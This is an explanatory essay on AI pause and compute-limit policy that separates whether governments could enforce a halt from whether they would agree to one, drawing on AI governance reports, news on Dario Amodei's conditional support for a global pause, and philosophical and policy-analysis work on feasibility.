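# Feasible for Governments or Politically Achievable: Two Questions in AI Risk Policy

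## What are the two questions, and why are they confused?

In debates over the risks of artificial intelligence, people often say that a pause on AI is not feasible, and they can mean two different things. One is that governments could not enforce a pause, because companies would keep training new systems in secret and inspectors would miss them. The other is that governments will not agree to a pause, however good their inspectors are, because they want the technology themselves or fear that a rival will get it first. Someone can hold either view without the other. Counts of computer chips and tests of inspection methods are evidence about enforcement, while votes, polls and diplomacy are evidence about agreement.

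The first meaning is governmental feasibility, which is whether governments would probably succeed in carrying out a policy if they seriously tried. It depends on technical feasibility and state capacity. Technical feasibility is whether the tools a policy needs exist or engineers could build them in time. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, through staff, money, information, legal powers and enforcement. For example, a device that reports a chip's location is a matter of technical feasibility, while having enough agency staff to read the reports and a law that lets them enter the building is a matter of state capacity.

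The second meaning is political achievability, or whether governments can be brought to adopt a policy and keep it in force. This depends on political will, the readiness of those in power to adopt the policy and accept its burdens. A policy that a government refuses today may still be politically achievable, because the government may agree after an accident or an election.

Philosophers dispute whether unwillingness can itself make a policy infeasible, but there are clear cases in ordinary politics of policies that a government could carry out but that lack political support, and of the reverse. A country with a working tax office could double its fuel duty next month, but its government will not, because voters would punish it. Prohibition in the United States won enough support to amend the Constitution but failed to stop people from drinking.

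Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, voiced the second kind of doubt on December 6, 2026. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that he opposed a pause by the US industry alone and called the chances of China joining a global one "very low", "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support a pause only if it was global and others could verify it. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* on the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that he thought such a pause was even less likely to last. Achievability includes keeping a policy in force as well as getting it adopted, because a policy can fail after it is adopted.

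### What the proposals would limit

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. Developers train a model by having a computer repeatedly adjust the weights until the model performs well on vast amounts of data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does.

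Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. (Many writers also use "compute" to mean the chips.) AI chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of these steps at once. Most are GPUs, which engineers first designed for computer graphics. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Much of AI policy depends on this difference.

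Chips attract regulators because they are physical objects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give four reasons for governing AI through chips: large numbers of them are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, officials can count them, and few firms make them. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants frontier AI development to stop. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, the campaign group PauseAI identifies the narrowest points of the supply chain: only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and only Taiwan's TSMC can manufacture those chips.

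Proposals for using this leverage, or for regulating without it, range from light to drastic. Reporting rules require developers to tell the government what their models can do, what has gone wrong and how much hardware they own. Licensing goes further and forbids a company to proceed without permission. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith describes a licensing rule that would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the developer met clear safety standards. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks developers should have to make a case at least as detailed as those already required for nuclear power and commercial flight. Some proposals combine lighter and stricter measures. Amodei's five principles for legislation, as 杨's report lists them, are mandatory risk assessments, independent audits,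 assessors embedded in the companies, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days before AI systems help to improve their successors, and controls on the pace of frontier development.

A compute limit forbids training above a set amount of computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarizes an earlier debate in which participants disagreed about what "pause" meant and whether one was possible. They roughly agreed that a successful pause would ban models above a threshold such as the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and that governments would monitor high-performance chips at home and cut off exports to countries that stayed out.

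A halt is an enforced stop to all training above such a limit, and a pause is a halt meant to be temporary. The intended length of a pause varies a great deal. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider a halt lasting decades. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

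The essay *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* argues that rules meant to make AI development or use safe are harder to monitor and enforce than a stop, although it would be natural to assume that stricter policies are harder to enforce. The argument has some merit, because an inspector checking a stop needs to find out whether a large training run is taking place, while an inspector checking a safety rule has to judge whether the run is safe. A policy's strictness is probably a better guide to how hard it will be to pass than to how hard it will be to enforce.

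### Four combinations and their remedies

Answering yes or no to each of the two questions gives four combinations. The policies below are examples, and each placement is a judgment about conditions in late 2026.

| | Governments are likely to adopt it | Governments are unlikely to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments could carry it out | Reporting duties for frontier developers. Remedy: neither persuasion nor new machinery; pass the law. | A US–Chinese limit on training compute. Remedy: persuasion. |
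| Governments could not carry it out | A ban on harmful uses of models that anyone can download. Remedy: engineering and institution-building. | A worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable. Remedy: both. |

Reporting duties ask for information that developers mostly have already. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware as part of a package with relatively small costs today. The case that these duties are likely to be adopted rests on that low cost and on requests for government rules from the heads of the leading companies. It does not depend on enthusiasm in Washington, where several Republicans are reluctant to regulate AI at all.

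The compute limit is the hardest to classify. According to Barnett, states would have to prohibit training runs above the threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. Equipment there would check that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training, and officials would track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites. Each state would have to let the others verify all this. The scheme looks workable because chips are concentrated in relatively few large data centers, although the verification methods are still immature. Political will is the larger obstacle. Scher and colleagues, who want such an agreement, concede that the United States and China are not worried enough about superintelligence to sign one.

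Downloadable models pose the opposite problem. A legislature can outlaw harmful uses with little political opposition, since hardly anyone will campaign for the right to them. But a user with a copy of the weights and a few GPUs can run the model without anyone's permission and remove its safeguards. Barnett judges that if a dangerous model leaked or its developer released it, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible. Addressing this problem requires engineering and building institutions, but engineering may not help with copies already in circulation. If it doesn't, governments would do better to act before release, though that is a different policy and its politics would differ too.

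A research ban is neither feasible for governments nor politically achievable. Governments might keep a register of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate. States that will not let inspectors into military data centers are unlikely to open classified research programs either. Barnett notes, however, that the number of people able to advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret.

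The compute limit overlaps with the research ban because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, which weakens any fixed threshold. Barnett thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. A short pause therefore fits fairly well in the persuasion cell, while a halt of several decades is closer to the cell that calls for both remedies. People who argue about "a pause" without saying how long may be talking about different cells.

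### How the questions run together

Everyday language adds to the confusion. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Tribe (2026) asked experts whether a global agreement to slow AI was achievable and how it would work. Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University of Wellington, replied that it was hard to see in the current geopolitical environment. He compared the Paris Agreement on climate, whose 1.5-degree aim the world missed, with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, where a clear alternative existed and acting cost far less. This is a sensible answer about political will, but it leaves open how anyone would police the agreement.

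The same happens in Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an explainer by the news agency AFP. It discusses whether a slowdown is "possible" mostly in terms of competition between companies, the Trump administration's reluctance and the rivalry with China. It raises a problem of control only near the end, when it describes the difficulty of governing models that users can modify.

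A better excuse for the confusion is that the two questions are connected. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable and gave reasons of both kinds together. He wrote that the formula for building powerful systems is simple, which suggests that nobody could contain it. He also wrote that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and that given the value of the technology and the "lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism", he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop. He uses a claim about enforcement as a premise in an argument about persuasion. The inference is reasonable, since a state has little reason to sign a pact it cannot check. But calling the idea "untenable" obscures the fact that building an enforcement mechanism would remove that premise without affecting the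 others.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, also mixes the two questions, but starts from the political one. It says the flaw in the case for a conditional pause is political, and describes restraint as a question of trust rather than engineering. It then asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honoring it. Confirming a freeze is partly an engineering problem, and states that distrust each other most need that confirmation.

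Specialists in AI policy already distinguish the two questions. Barnett and Scher end their research agenda with a list of assumptions that readers may dispute, two of which support the claim that a halt is feasible. The first, "political feasibility", is that the world can reach sufficient consensus for a coordinated, long-term halt. The second, "technical feasibility", is that there can be effective mechanisms to enforce it, such as monitoring chips and restricting certain research. They grant that the political will is currently lacking, so they ask governments to build the means of halting now, which they call an Off Switch, and decide later whether to use it.

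Their list has no separate entry for state capacity, though the body of the agenda contains many questions about it. One is whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under which legal powers. Better chip monitoring would not answer that question. PauseAI's page has the same two-part structure, with opinion polls under "political feasibility" and the chip supply chain under "technical enforceability". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) likewise treats political viability as a further consideration in designing a halt, separate from the technical measures it covers.

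Even careful authors can confuse the two questions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of methods for checking compliance, and assume for every rating that political will is as strong as it was in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. "High" means that there is no major technological hurdle, and "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. But "Low" covers a method that is "particularly politically intractable or a very difficult technological project". A method can therefore be rated "Low" for political reasons even though the ratings assume strong political will, and a reader can't tell from the rating whether the obstacle is political or technical. Scher and Thiergart do warn that the ratings are quick, preliminary estimates in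 which they have low confidence.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* separates developments that would make restraint harder "even given political consensus" from "risks to political feasibility". It puts weak deterrence and enforcement in the second group because leaders might be unwilling to punish violators, in extreme cases by military force. But enforcement involves both questions, since governments need the means to detect and punish violations (governmental feasibility) and the willingness to use them year after year (political achievability).

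The phrase "political feasibility" therefore needs care. For Barnett and Scher, it means that states can reach agreement. In *The Closing Window*, it also covers whether they would enforce the agreement afterward, and other authors use it for whether a government could make a policy work. Two people can both call a halt "politically infeasible" when one means that no president would sign it and the other means that no agency could run it.

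## Can a policy be feasible if nobody is willing to carry it out?

In 1998 the political philosopher Juha Räikkä distinguished "political feasibility" from "the feasibility condition in political theory". Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, reports his view that a theory can meet the feasibility condition even if the political will to put it into practice is missing. (She then uses "political feasibility" as another name for the feasibility condition, which reverses his usage.) Several later philosophers agree with Räikkä that a policy can be feasible even if nobody is willing to carry it out, while others think that some kinds of unwillingness limit what people can do.

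The disagreement matters because feasibility affects what people ought to do. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, defend a version in which someone ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. Under this principle, a person who carelessly misses the last flight to a friend's wedding no longer has a duty to attend, but may have a duty to call and apologize. If unwillingness made an act infeasible, though, a government could escape a duty by refusing to perform it.

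These philosophers write about refugees, poverty and health care rather than AI. They do not argue for applying their accounts to AI policy, which this section does as an illustration.

### Trying and succeeding

On one simple account, the more likely an agent is to do something, the more feasible it is. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, quotes the best-known counterexample, which David Estlund published in 2008. You could easily dance like a chicken in front of your boss, but you almost certainly never will. Southwood gives a political example in *The feasibility issue*: Australia could invade Tuvalu, but it is virtually certain not to.

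Plain probability goes wrong because it combines two quantities. Nobody does a thing deliberately without trying to, so:

P(agent does X) = P(agent tries to do X) × P(agent succeeds, given that it tries)

Someone who is very unlikely to do the chicken dance would still almost certainly succeed if they tried. Someone with no medical training would almost certainly fail at brain surgery, however eager they were to operate.

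Brennan and Southwood give the example of a father who is too lazy to watch his daughter play hockey on a Saturday morning. Nothing prevents him from going and he would give up little by doing so, so they think his going is perfectly feasible, although he will almost certainly stay in bed. They therefore define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", which leaves out how likely someone is to try. They don't specify how high a reasonable probability is. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes at least 50 percent for the sake of her argument, but is open to a different figure.

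Southwood later applied this conditional account to governments. The Australian government could process and resettle refugees in Australia instead of offshore, because it would succeed if it tried, even though it is strongly disposed not to try. It could not eradicate recreational drug use however hard it tried. A voter who wants both policies would have to persuade the government to try the first, but the second is closer to impossible.

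Governmental feasibility applies this conditional account to governments, and the word "seriously" in its definition matters. Stemplowska counts only a sustained attempt as trying. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, similarly proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to "try and not give up". Suppose a government began a halt on AI training and dropped it a month later because companies complained. On either definition, that failure would be evidence about political achievability, but little evidence about whether the government could enforce a halt.

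### Hard constraints, soft constraints and other people's will

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, propose two tests, one categorical and one comparative, which Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes in full. Under the binary test, it is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome through some action only if doing so is compatible with every hard constraint. Hard constraints are limits that nobody can breach, such as the laws of logic and physics. The scalar test ranks the outcomes that pass. One outcome is more feasible than another if, given the soft constraints, an agent who tried to bring it about would be more likely to succeed. Soft constraints are obstacles that people can wear down over time, such as an entrenched economic system or a hostile culture. (Jewell and Cherp have since used definitions from this literature in their work on climate policy.)

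Lawford-Smith puts the tests into symbols, where O is an outcome and A is an action open to some agent:

Binary: O is feasible if and only if there is an A such that P(O | A) > 0

Scalar: the feasibility of O = P(O | the best available A)

She specifies the best action because the chance of success depends on what someone tries. Throwing a brick at a window is more likely to break it than staring at it. She also concedes that a binary test this weak is unlikely to rule out much. A worldwide ban on AI research would pass, since no law of nature prevents it. Some hard constraints are temporary, such as the size of this year's budget or workforce, and these might rule out a plan to inspect every data center in the world by next week. Only the scalar test distinguishes between most AI proposals.

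The agent's own motivation doesn't count in either test. Lawford-Smith leaves it out because she doesn't want to let agents "off the moral hook", since someone's unwillingness to do something is no reason to withdraw the claim that they ought to do it. Other people's motivation does count, as a soft constraint, because it is part of the circumstances in which the agent acts. Her example is emigration from North Korea. Lifting the restrictions on leaving is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, even though he is unwilling to do it. Taking in North Korean emigrants is barely feasible for Australia, because he would have to lift the restrictions first.

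The same policy can therefore be easy for one agent and nearly hopeless for another. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, gives the example of US health care reform. For members of Congress and the president, reform takes little more than voting for a bill and signing it. Those who do so may lose the next election, but Silva treats this as a risk that doesn't affect feasibility. Campaigners outside government need far more time and money because they must first persuade voters and politicians. By the same reasoning, a US law limiting training compute is highly feasible for Congress to pass and much less feasible for a pressure group to obtain. Anyone who calls such a law infeasible should specify which agent they mean.

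### Costs and resources

Cost-based accounts of feasibility give more weight to unwillingness. These accounts, which Southwood attributes to Räikkä, Allen Buchanan and David Miller, equate the feasible with what an agent can achieve without undue cost. In Miller's version the cost is subjective, and an act is too costly if it conflicts with the agent's fundamental values and convictions. A halt might then be infeasible for a government only because it regards technological leadership as essential to the nation.

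Southwood objects that cost and feasibility are different questions, since one can always reply, "Yes, it would be extremely costly, but is it infeasible?" Deliberation can set aside an infeasible option, but it must still consider a very costly one if the alternatives cost even more. He also cites unpublished work with Matthew Lindauer, which found that people hesitate to call a very costly act feasible, but that the hesitation can disappear once someone spells out the costs. This suggests that cost is not part of what "feasible" means. The objection looks right for AI policy. Someone who calls a halt infeasible because it would forgo too many medical and economic benefits is arguing about whether a halt is worth having, and neither better inspections nor a change of government would answer that argument.

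In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens adapts the economist's production possibility frontier, which marks the limit of what an economy can produce with its labor, capital and technology. Wiens's version covers all the resources people need to change the world, including institutional capacity and political will. On this account, an outcome is feasible only if people can bring it about with the resources they have now or could build up from them. People can convert one kind of resource into another, for instance by using institutions to encourage public spirit, but whatever they use for one goal is unavailable for others. Motivation affects feasibility because money and technology achieve nothing if nobody is willing to use them.

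On Wiens's account, unwillingness makes an option infeasible only when people find themselves incapable of choosing it, given their fears and prejudices and the norms and incentives around them. If a president merely prefers not to sign an agreement, signing it is still within the limits of his or her motivation.

Wiens gives two reasons not to assume that agents try. The first is how people use the word "feasible". Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, said that it was "not feasible" for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because its growth would suffer. Wiens takes Ghosh to be counting the government's reluctance as a constraint. The second reason, which is more relevant to rival states, is that agents with good motives can fail to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do their share. Wiens thinks this is probably why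 international economic cooperation broke down between the two world wars. An account of feasibility that assumes everyone tries leaves this obstacle out.

Silva replies that resources belong to particular agents rather than to the world at large, so campaigners may lack resources that a legislature has. Southwood argues that Wiens's account is incomplete because it explains motivational resources by people's capacity to be motivated, and the nature of such capacities is itself in dispute.

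### The swimmer and the jellyfish

Hamlin remarks that the conditional account needs to explain the idea of trying much more fully, and the hardest cases for the account involve people who cannot bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that a swimmer is drowning off his favorite beach, in water that contains harmless jellyfish. Phelps would easily save the swimmer if he tried, but he has no prospect of overcoming the phobia. Because he would succeed if he tried, the conditional account implies that the rescue is feasible for him, so we cannot deny that he ought to attempt it on the ground that it is infeasible. Many people find this mistaken. Southwood, who had helped to devise the account, came to regard this kind of inability to try as a serious problem for it.

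One possible defense of the conditional account is that Phelps is able to save the swimmer and just can't bring himself to do it. Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, argue that this distinction doesn't rescue the account, because it can't handle the phobia without exposing the account to new counterexamples.

Estlund accepts the distinction. He grants that "can't do" cancels a duty but points out that "won't do" does not, since people fail to do easy things all the time. He argues that "can't will" belongs with "won't do", so it doesn't cancel a duty either. For example, some men cannot stand to attend a business meeting with a woman. A person arranging the meeting may have to plan around that aversion, but the men still have a duty not to discriminate. Estlund thinks excluding women from economic power would remain unjust even if the aversion were part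 of human nature.

Wiens (2016) counters in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* that a motivational failing can limit a duty if the person has made a good-faith effort to overcome it.

 

*Reply to Wiens* (Estlund 2015) illustrates the dispute with two would-be authors. Danny abandons his book as soon as it requires hard work, and Wiens and Estlund agree he is able to write one. Claudia works hard for a long time, then gives up because she dreads a bad reception. On Wiens's view she may be unable to write a book, while Estlund thinks she is able because only her giving up prevents her from finishing.

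Estlund's best case against the good-faith test is an investor called Janna, who correctly believes she ought to keep her money out of apartheid South Africa. She holds out for a long time, forgoing tens of thousands of dollars, but the mounting cost eventually wears her down and she invests. If good-faith failure amounted to inability, she would have had no duty to stay out. A state that honored a halt for several years and then resumed training as the lost revenue grew would be in Janna's position. This would be a failure of will under Estlund's reasoning, which seems a better description than inability because the state could have continued the halt.

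Estlund does allow for exceptions. Most people climbing a very high ladder reach rungs they are reluctant to climb but could. Higher up, fear may stop them from thinking straight, and there they may really be unable to go on. His answer about Phelps would presumably depend on whether the phobia is more like the reluctance or the disabling fear. Berg (2022), in *Which Limitations Block Requirements?*, thinks Estlund still draws the line in the wrong place. She argues that ordinary limits of motivation can be genuine inabilities, just as some people cannot understand what a duty demands of them however long they persevere.

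Stemplowska proposes that an agent is merely unwilling, rather than unable, if some conceivable incentive would get it to try. Someone who normally cannot approach a spider, but would do so for the sake of her child's happiness, is able to approach spiders. Someone close to death from exhaustion is unable to stay awake, because no reward would make that possible. The incentive need not exist, and even an offer of immortality would count. Stemplowska makes an exception for people whom no incentive would move because they think the act is wrong, and counts them as able to do it. Almost any government that refuses to limit AI would count as unwilling on this test, since some security guarantee or sum of money would presumably change its mind. This helps in judging the government, but is little use to a negotiator who has no such incentive to offer.

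### Who has to try?

The conditional account also needs an agent to do the trying. Brennan and Southwood include collective agents such as governments and companies, but they warn that people who say "we ought to do this" often mean that particular other people should. The group that has the duty must be the same group for which the act is feasible. "If governments tried" is similarly ambiguous, because it may refer to one government, to each government separately or to all of them acting together.

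For Lawford-Smith, a set of individuals counts as an agent only if it has a procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members. A fruit pickers' union qualifies, but a crowd of strangers near a vineyard does not. Every country could take steps now that would together lead to a carbon-neutral world. She denies that this makes carbon neutrality feasible, because this reasoning ignores how hard it is to get countries to act together.

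Stemplowska shows how the conditional account can go wrong without this restriction. In her example, everyone on Earth who is able to touch their own nose has to do so next Tuesday. If they all tried, they would very probably succeed, so the account makes the plan more feasible than a football team's plan to score a goal. She explains that billions of people have no way of finding out by Tuesday that anyone needs them to do it. She therefore adds the condition that participants must be able to know what their part is. Two people in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, could save a life by pressing the same number. If they cannot communicate, saving the life is possible but not feasible.

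Stemplowska applies the same reasoning to Estlund's case of two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die without both surgery and stitching. Surgery alone would make the death agonizing, and stitching alone is pointless. Each doctor is going golfing whatever the other does. Neither seems to act wrongly individually, since the other will be absent, yet the patient dies needlessly. She concludes that if the doctors cannot communicate and each has good reason to expect the other to stay away, saving the patient is not feasible for them.

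The United States and China can communicate, so they don't face the problem of the noses or the buttons. Their difficulty is closer to the one Wiens describes, in which Patch promises to come to the hospital but has often broken such promises. Slice now knows what each of them has to do but still has reason not to cut. A state that doubts its rival's promise to stop training is in a similar position if it believes that stopping alone would leave it worse off. Southwood makes the general point that showing each member of a group can do its part doesn't show that the members can work together. Adding up what each government could do on its own therefore doesn't settle what they could do jointly.

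The same problem arises on a smaller scale within a single government. If "the United States tries" means that the president tries, Congress and the courts are among the obstacles, but not if it means that all the branches try together. State capacity looks much greater on the second reading, so anyone assessing governmental feasibility has to specify which parts of the government they assume are trying.

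Southwood doubts that every question of feasibility is about what some agent can do. Democracy might be feasible in Equatorial Guinea because institutions and social norms could evolve gradually, even if no person or group could bring it about. Restraint in AI development might conceivably spread between countries in the same way, without a treaty. We would overlook that possibility if we asked only what would happen "if governments tried".

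### "It is infeasible for the United States and China to agree"

Whether it is feasible for both countries to adopt and keep a limit on training compute depends on which account of feasibility we use.

| Account | When the sentence would be true |
|---|---|
| Plain probability | If a lasting agreement is very unlikely for any reason, including unwillingness |
| Conditional on trying | If both governments would probably fail even after a serious, sustained attempt |
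| Binary test | If an agreement would breach a hard constraint |
| Scalar test | To a degree that depends on whose attempt is in question |
| Cost-based | If an agreement would impose undue costs |
| Resources | If the two countries could not build up the necessary means and motivation from what they have now |
| Incentives | If no conceivable incentive would make both governments try and probably succeed |

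The conditional account separates will from ability most cleanly. It makes the sentence false if two governments that both wanted a limit could write one and make it work, however little they want one today. The binary test separates the two just as sharply, but it makes the sentence false almost automatically. Wiens's account blurs them most, because it can count a lack of trust between the two governments as a shortage of resources, just like a lack of inspectors.

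In the scalar test, the line between will and ability depends on who is trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that China would join if the United States made its best offer, and an 80 percent chance that an agreement would work if both joined. If the two governments try together, the feasibility of a working agreement is 0.8. For the United States alone it is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, because China's reluctance is now part of the circumstances. If the United States were equally unlikely to accept China's best offer, each government could truthfully say that an agreement was barely feasible for it because of the other, but this would not show that the two countries were unable to agree. When Amodei doubts that China would join a pause, he is likewise treating China's will as a limit on what the United States can achieve.

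We can't decide between these accounts by looking at ordinary language. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, observes that competent speakers use "feasible" both with and without a condition about will, and that neither is a misuse. He later proposes that calling an act feasible marks it as a fit subject for deliberation about whether to do it.

Carey thinks that different purposes call for different accounts of feasibility, which seems the most useful position for policy. He imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and know that voters respond more to its expense than to appeals to human dignity. The voters could feasibly vote for abolition out of respect for dignity, and we may blame them for not doing so, but the activists cannot feasibly make them. A campaign that assumed they could would waste its money. Despite his strict view of duty, Estlund agrees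 on the practical point and calls an institutional proposal "worthless" if it ignores how people will behave. His *Precis of Utopophobia* adds that even if a society ought to build certain institutions and comply with them, it may be wrong to build them when it will not comply.

If a government has a duty to limit AI development and could do so, its reluctance therefore does not excuse it. Anyone drafting an agreement for that government to sign still has to ask whether the government would comply, since an agreement that one side honors and the other breaks could be worse than none.

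## How do policy analysts separate capacity from will?

Early definitions of political feasibility in policy analysis mixed ability with likelihood. *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (Dror, 1969) defined it partly as an actor's ability to influence and carry out policies, and partly as the probability of each policy option. *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy* (Skodvin, 2007) quotes a similarly mixed definition from 1985: the relative likelihood that a proposal "could be adopted and implemented" so as to solve or ease a problem. If a proposal scores badly on either definition, we can't tell whether the obstacle is in the legislature or in the agency that would do the work. Other analysts do separate capacity from will, though not all in the same way.

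### Constraints outside the policymaker's control

Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that people use the term loosely and confuse it with political cost. He argued that an analyst who calls a policy politically infeasible should be able to name the constraint that blocks it. A constraint, in the wording Skodvin quotes, is any feature of the environment that can affect a policy's results and "is not under the control of the policy maker". A feasible policy satisfies all its constraints, whether technological, economic or political. Political constraints come from limited political resources, limits on who may gain or lose from a policy, and the institutions it must pass through.

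Majone counts other people's unwillingness as a constraint on a policymaker, as he would a shortage of engineers, but he does not count the policymaker's own unwillingness. If a prime minister's coalition partner would bring down the government over a carbon tax, that is a constraint, but the prime minister's own dislike of the tax is not. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's scalar test treats other people's unwillingness in much the same way. Majone's distinction suits an adviser with one client better than someone judging a whole government, whose branches can obstruct one another.

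In a companion paper, Majone (1974), in *The Role of Constraints in Policy Analysis*, sorted constraints by where they come from. Some are logical. His example is a theorem by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby about a controller with *m* possible responses to a system with *n* possible states. If each response leads to a different outcome in every state, then:

number of different outcomes ≥ *n* / *m*

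A regulator with 5 responses to 100 kinds of problem would be left with at least 20 different outcomes, however determined it was. Only a larger set of responses or a simpler system would lower that minimum. Empirical constraints are patterns that new evidence might revise, such as the tendency for leaders to have less control over an organization as it grows.

Policy constraints involve will because they come from a prior decision or convention, as when a manager looking for savings rules out any cut in service. Majone notes that a policy constraint, once adopted, narrows the options just as any other constraint does, but it is the only kind for which it makes sense to calculate the gain from relaxing it. For example, a government that refuses to admit foreign inspectors can ask what it would gain by admitting them. He also warns that whoever chooses the constraints can make the power of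 the person who chooses the goal "largely illusory". When officials tell a minister that something can't be done, they may be describing an existing limit or imposing one themselves.

### Programs that fail after adoption

Majone observed that planners often treat the problems of carrying out a plan as secondary, and then have to revise the plan when difficulties arise in the field. The classic study of such difficulties is *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* describes their case as an ambitious federal attempt to reduce persistent unemployment among minorities in Oakland, California, in the late 1960s. Washington had approved the program, but its construction projects had long delays and cost overruns. *The EDA in Oakland*, a review of the book, quotes its diagnosis, "the complexity of joint action".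 Many participants had to give approvals and clearances, and their agreements then had to last.

Pressman and Wildavsky compared the process to multiplying probabilities. Suppose a program needs 30 independent approvals and each has a 95 percent chance. The chance of getting them all is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. If officials can ask once more after each refusal, with the same chance of success, the chance of each approval rises to 99.75 percent and the program's chance rises to about 93 percent. Such persistence depends on will as well as on staff and money.

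The will to act also varied in Oakland. The agency's Washington staff apparently felt less urgency than the task force on the ground, so some of the delay may have come from officials who could have moved faster. Oakland's mayor, John Reading, disputed the verdict of failure, objecting that the port had reported more than 5,000 new jobs.

*The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) separates deciding from doing by date, counting as implementation only what happens after a legislature has passed a law and committed the funds, or a court has issued a ruling. Anyone can apply this rule, but it is a poor way to tell will from capacity. For example, a legislature that cuts an inspectorate's budget two years after creating it has lost the will to continue, even though the cut happens during implementation.

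### Support, operations and the reach of the state

Mark Moore's "strategic triangle", which he developed at Harvard for public managers, separates will from capacity more directly. According to Moore and Khagram, managers using it ask what "public value" their organization seeks to produce, what sources of legitimacy and support will authorize it to act and supply the resources, and what operational capabilities it has or must develop. In *Creating Public Value*, Moore describes the triangle as a tool for spotting opportunities, planning, and monitoring progress.

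In the triangle, support corresponds roughly to political achievability, and operational capability to governmental feasibility. Value is separate from both, much as Southwood keeps cost separate from feasibility. Capability still depends partly on support, because supporters fund staff and equipment.

The idea of state capacity owes much to the sociologist Michael Mann, who distinguished two kinds of state power in 1984. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. An emperor might be able to execute any courtier and still fail to collect a tax in a distant province. Leaders of a modern democracy have to bargain over a tax law, but once it passes, employers deduct the tax from workers' wages.

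The idea of state capacity comes from that of infrastructural power. Despotic power is harder to classify as capacity or will because it is freedom from people who could object, rather than a wish to act or the machinery for acting.

### Feasible in a model

Researchers have probably done the most to measure these ideas in climate policy. They plan emissions cuts with integrated assessment models, which are large simulations of the economy, energy, land use and climate. In a standard run, the modeler limits total carbon dioxide emissions and the program looks for the cheapest way to stay within the limit. A path is infeasible if the program finds no solution under its assumptions. Government action is usually represented by a carbon price that is the same everywhere and rises until emissions fall far enough, and the model doesn't account for whether a government would lose an election over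 that price.

A path can therefore be feasible even if no government would follow it. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) cites an estimate that the highest carbon price Americans would tolerate is about a hundredth of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by each extra ton. The cheapest cuts may also be hard for governments to carry out. *Feasible futures*, a policy brief from the Austrian research institute IIASA, notes that least-cost scenarios put most of the effort in countries with lower institutional capacity, because cuts tend to cost less there.

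Jewell and Cherp argue in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* that adding up costs more carefully would not be enough to judge political feasibility. Climate mitigation models mostly count economic costs and leave out political ones such as lost votes. They also total the costs for whole regions, although politicians respond to what they themselves stand to lose. Whether a cost stops an actor depends on that actor's capacity to bear it.

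They instead propose three questions from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith. "Feasibility of what?" breaks a target into actions, such as ending coal power by 2050. "Feasible when and where?" puts each action in context. For example, a carbon tax is easier to impose in Sweden, which has clean electricity, than in Indonesia, where the grid runs largely on coal and poor people spend much more of their income on energy. "Feasible for whom?" identifies who would have to act, what burden that would place on them and whether they could bear it.

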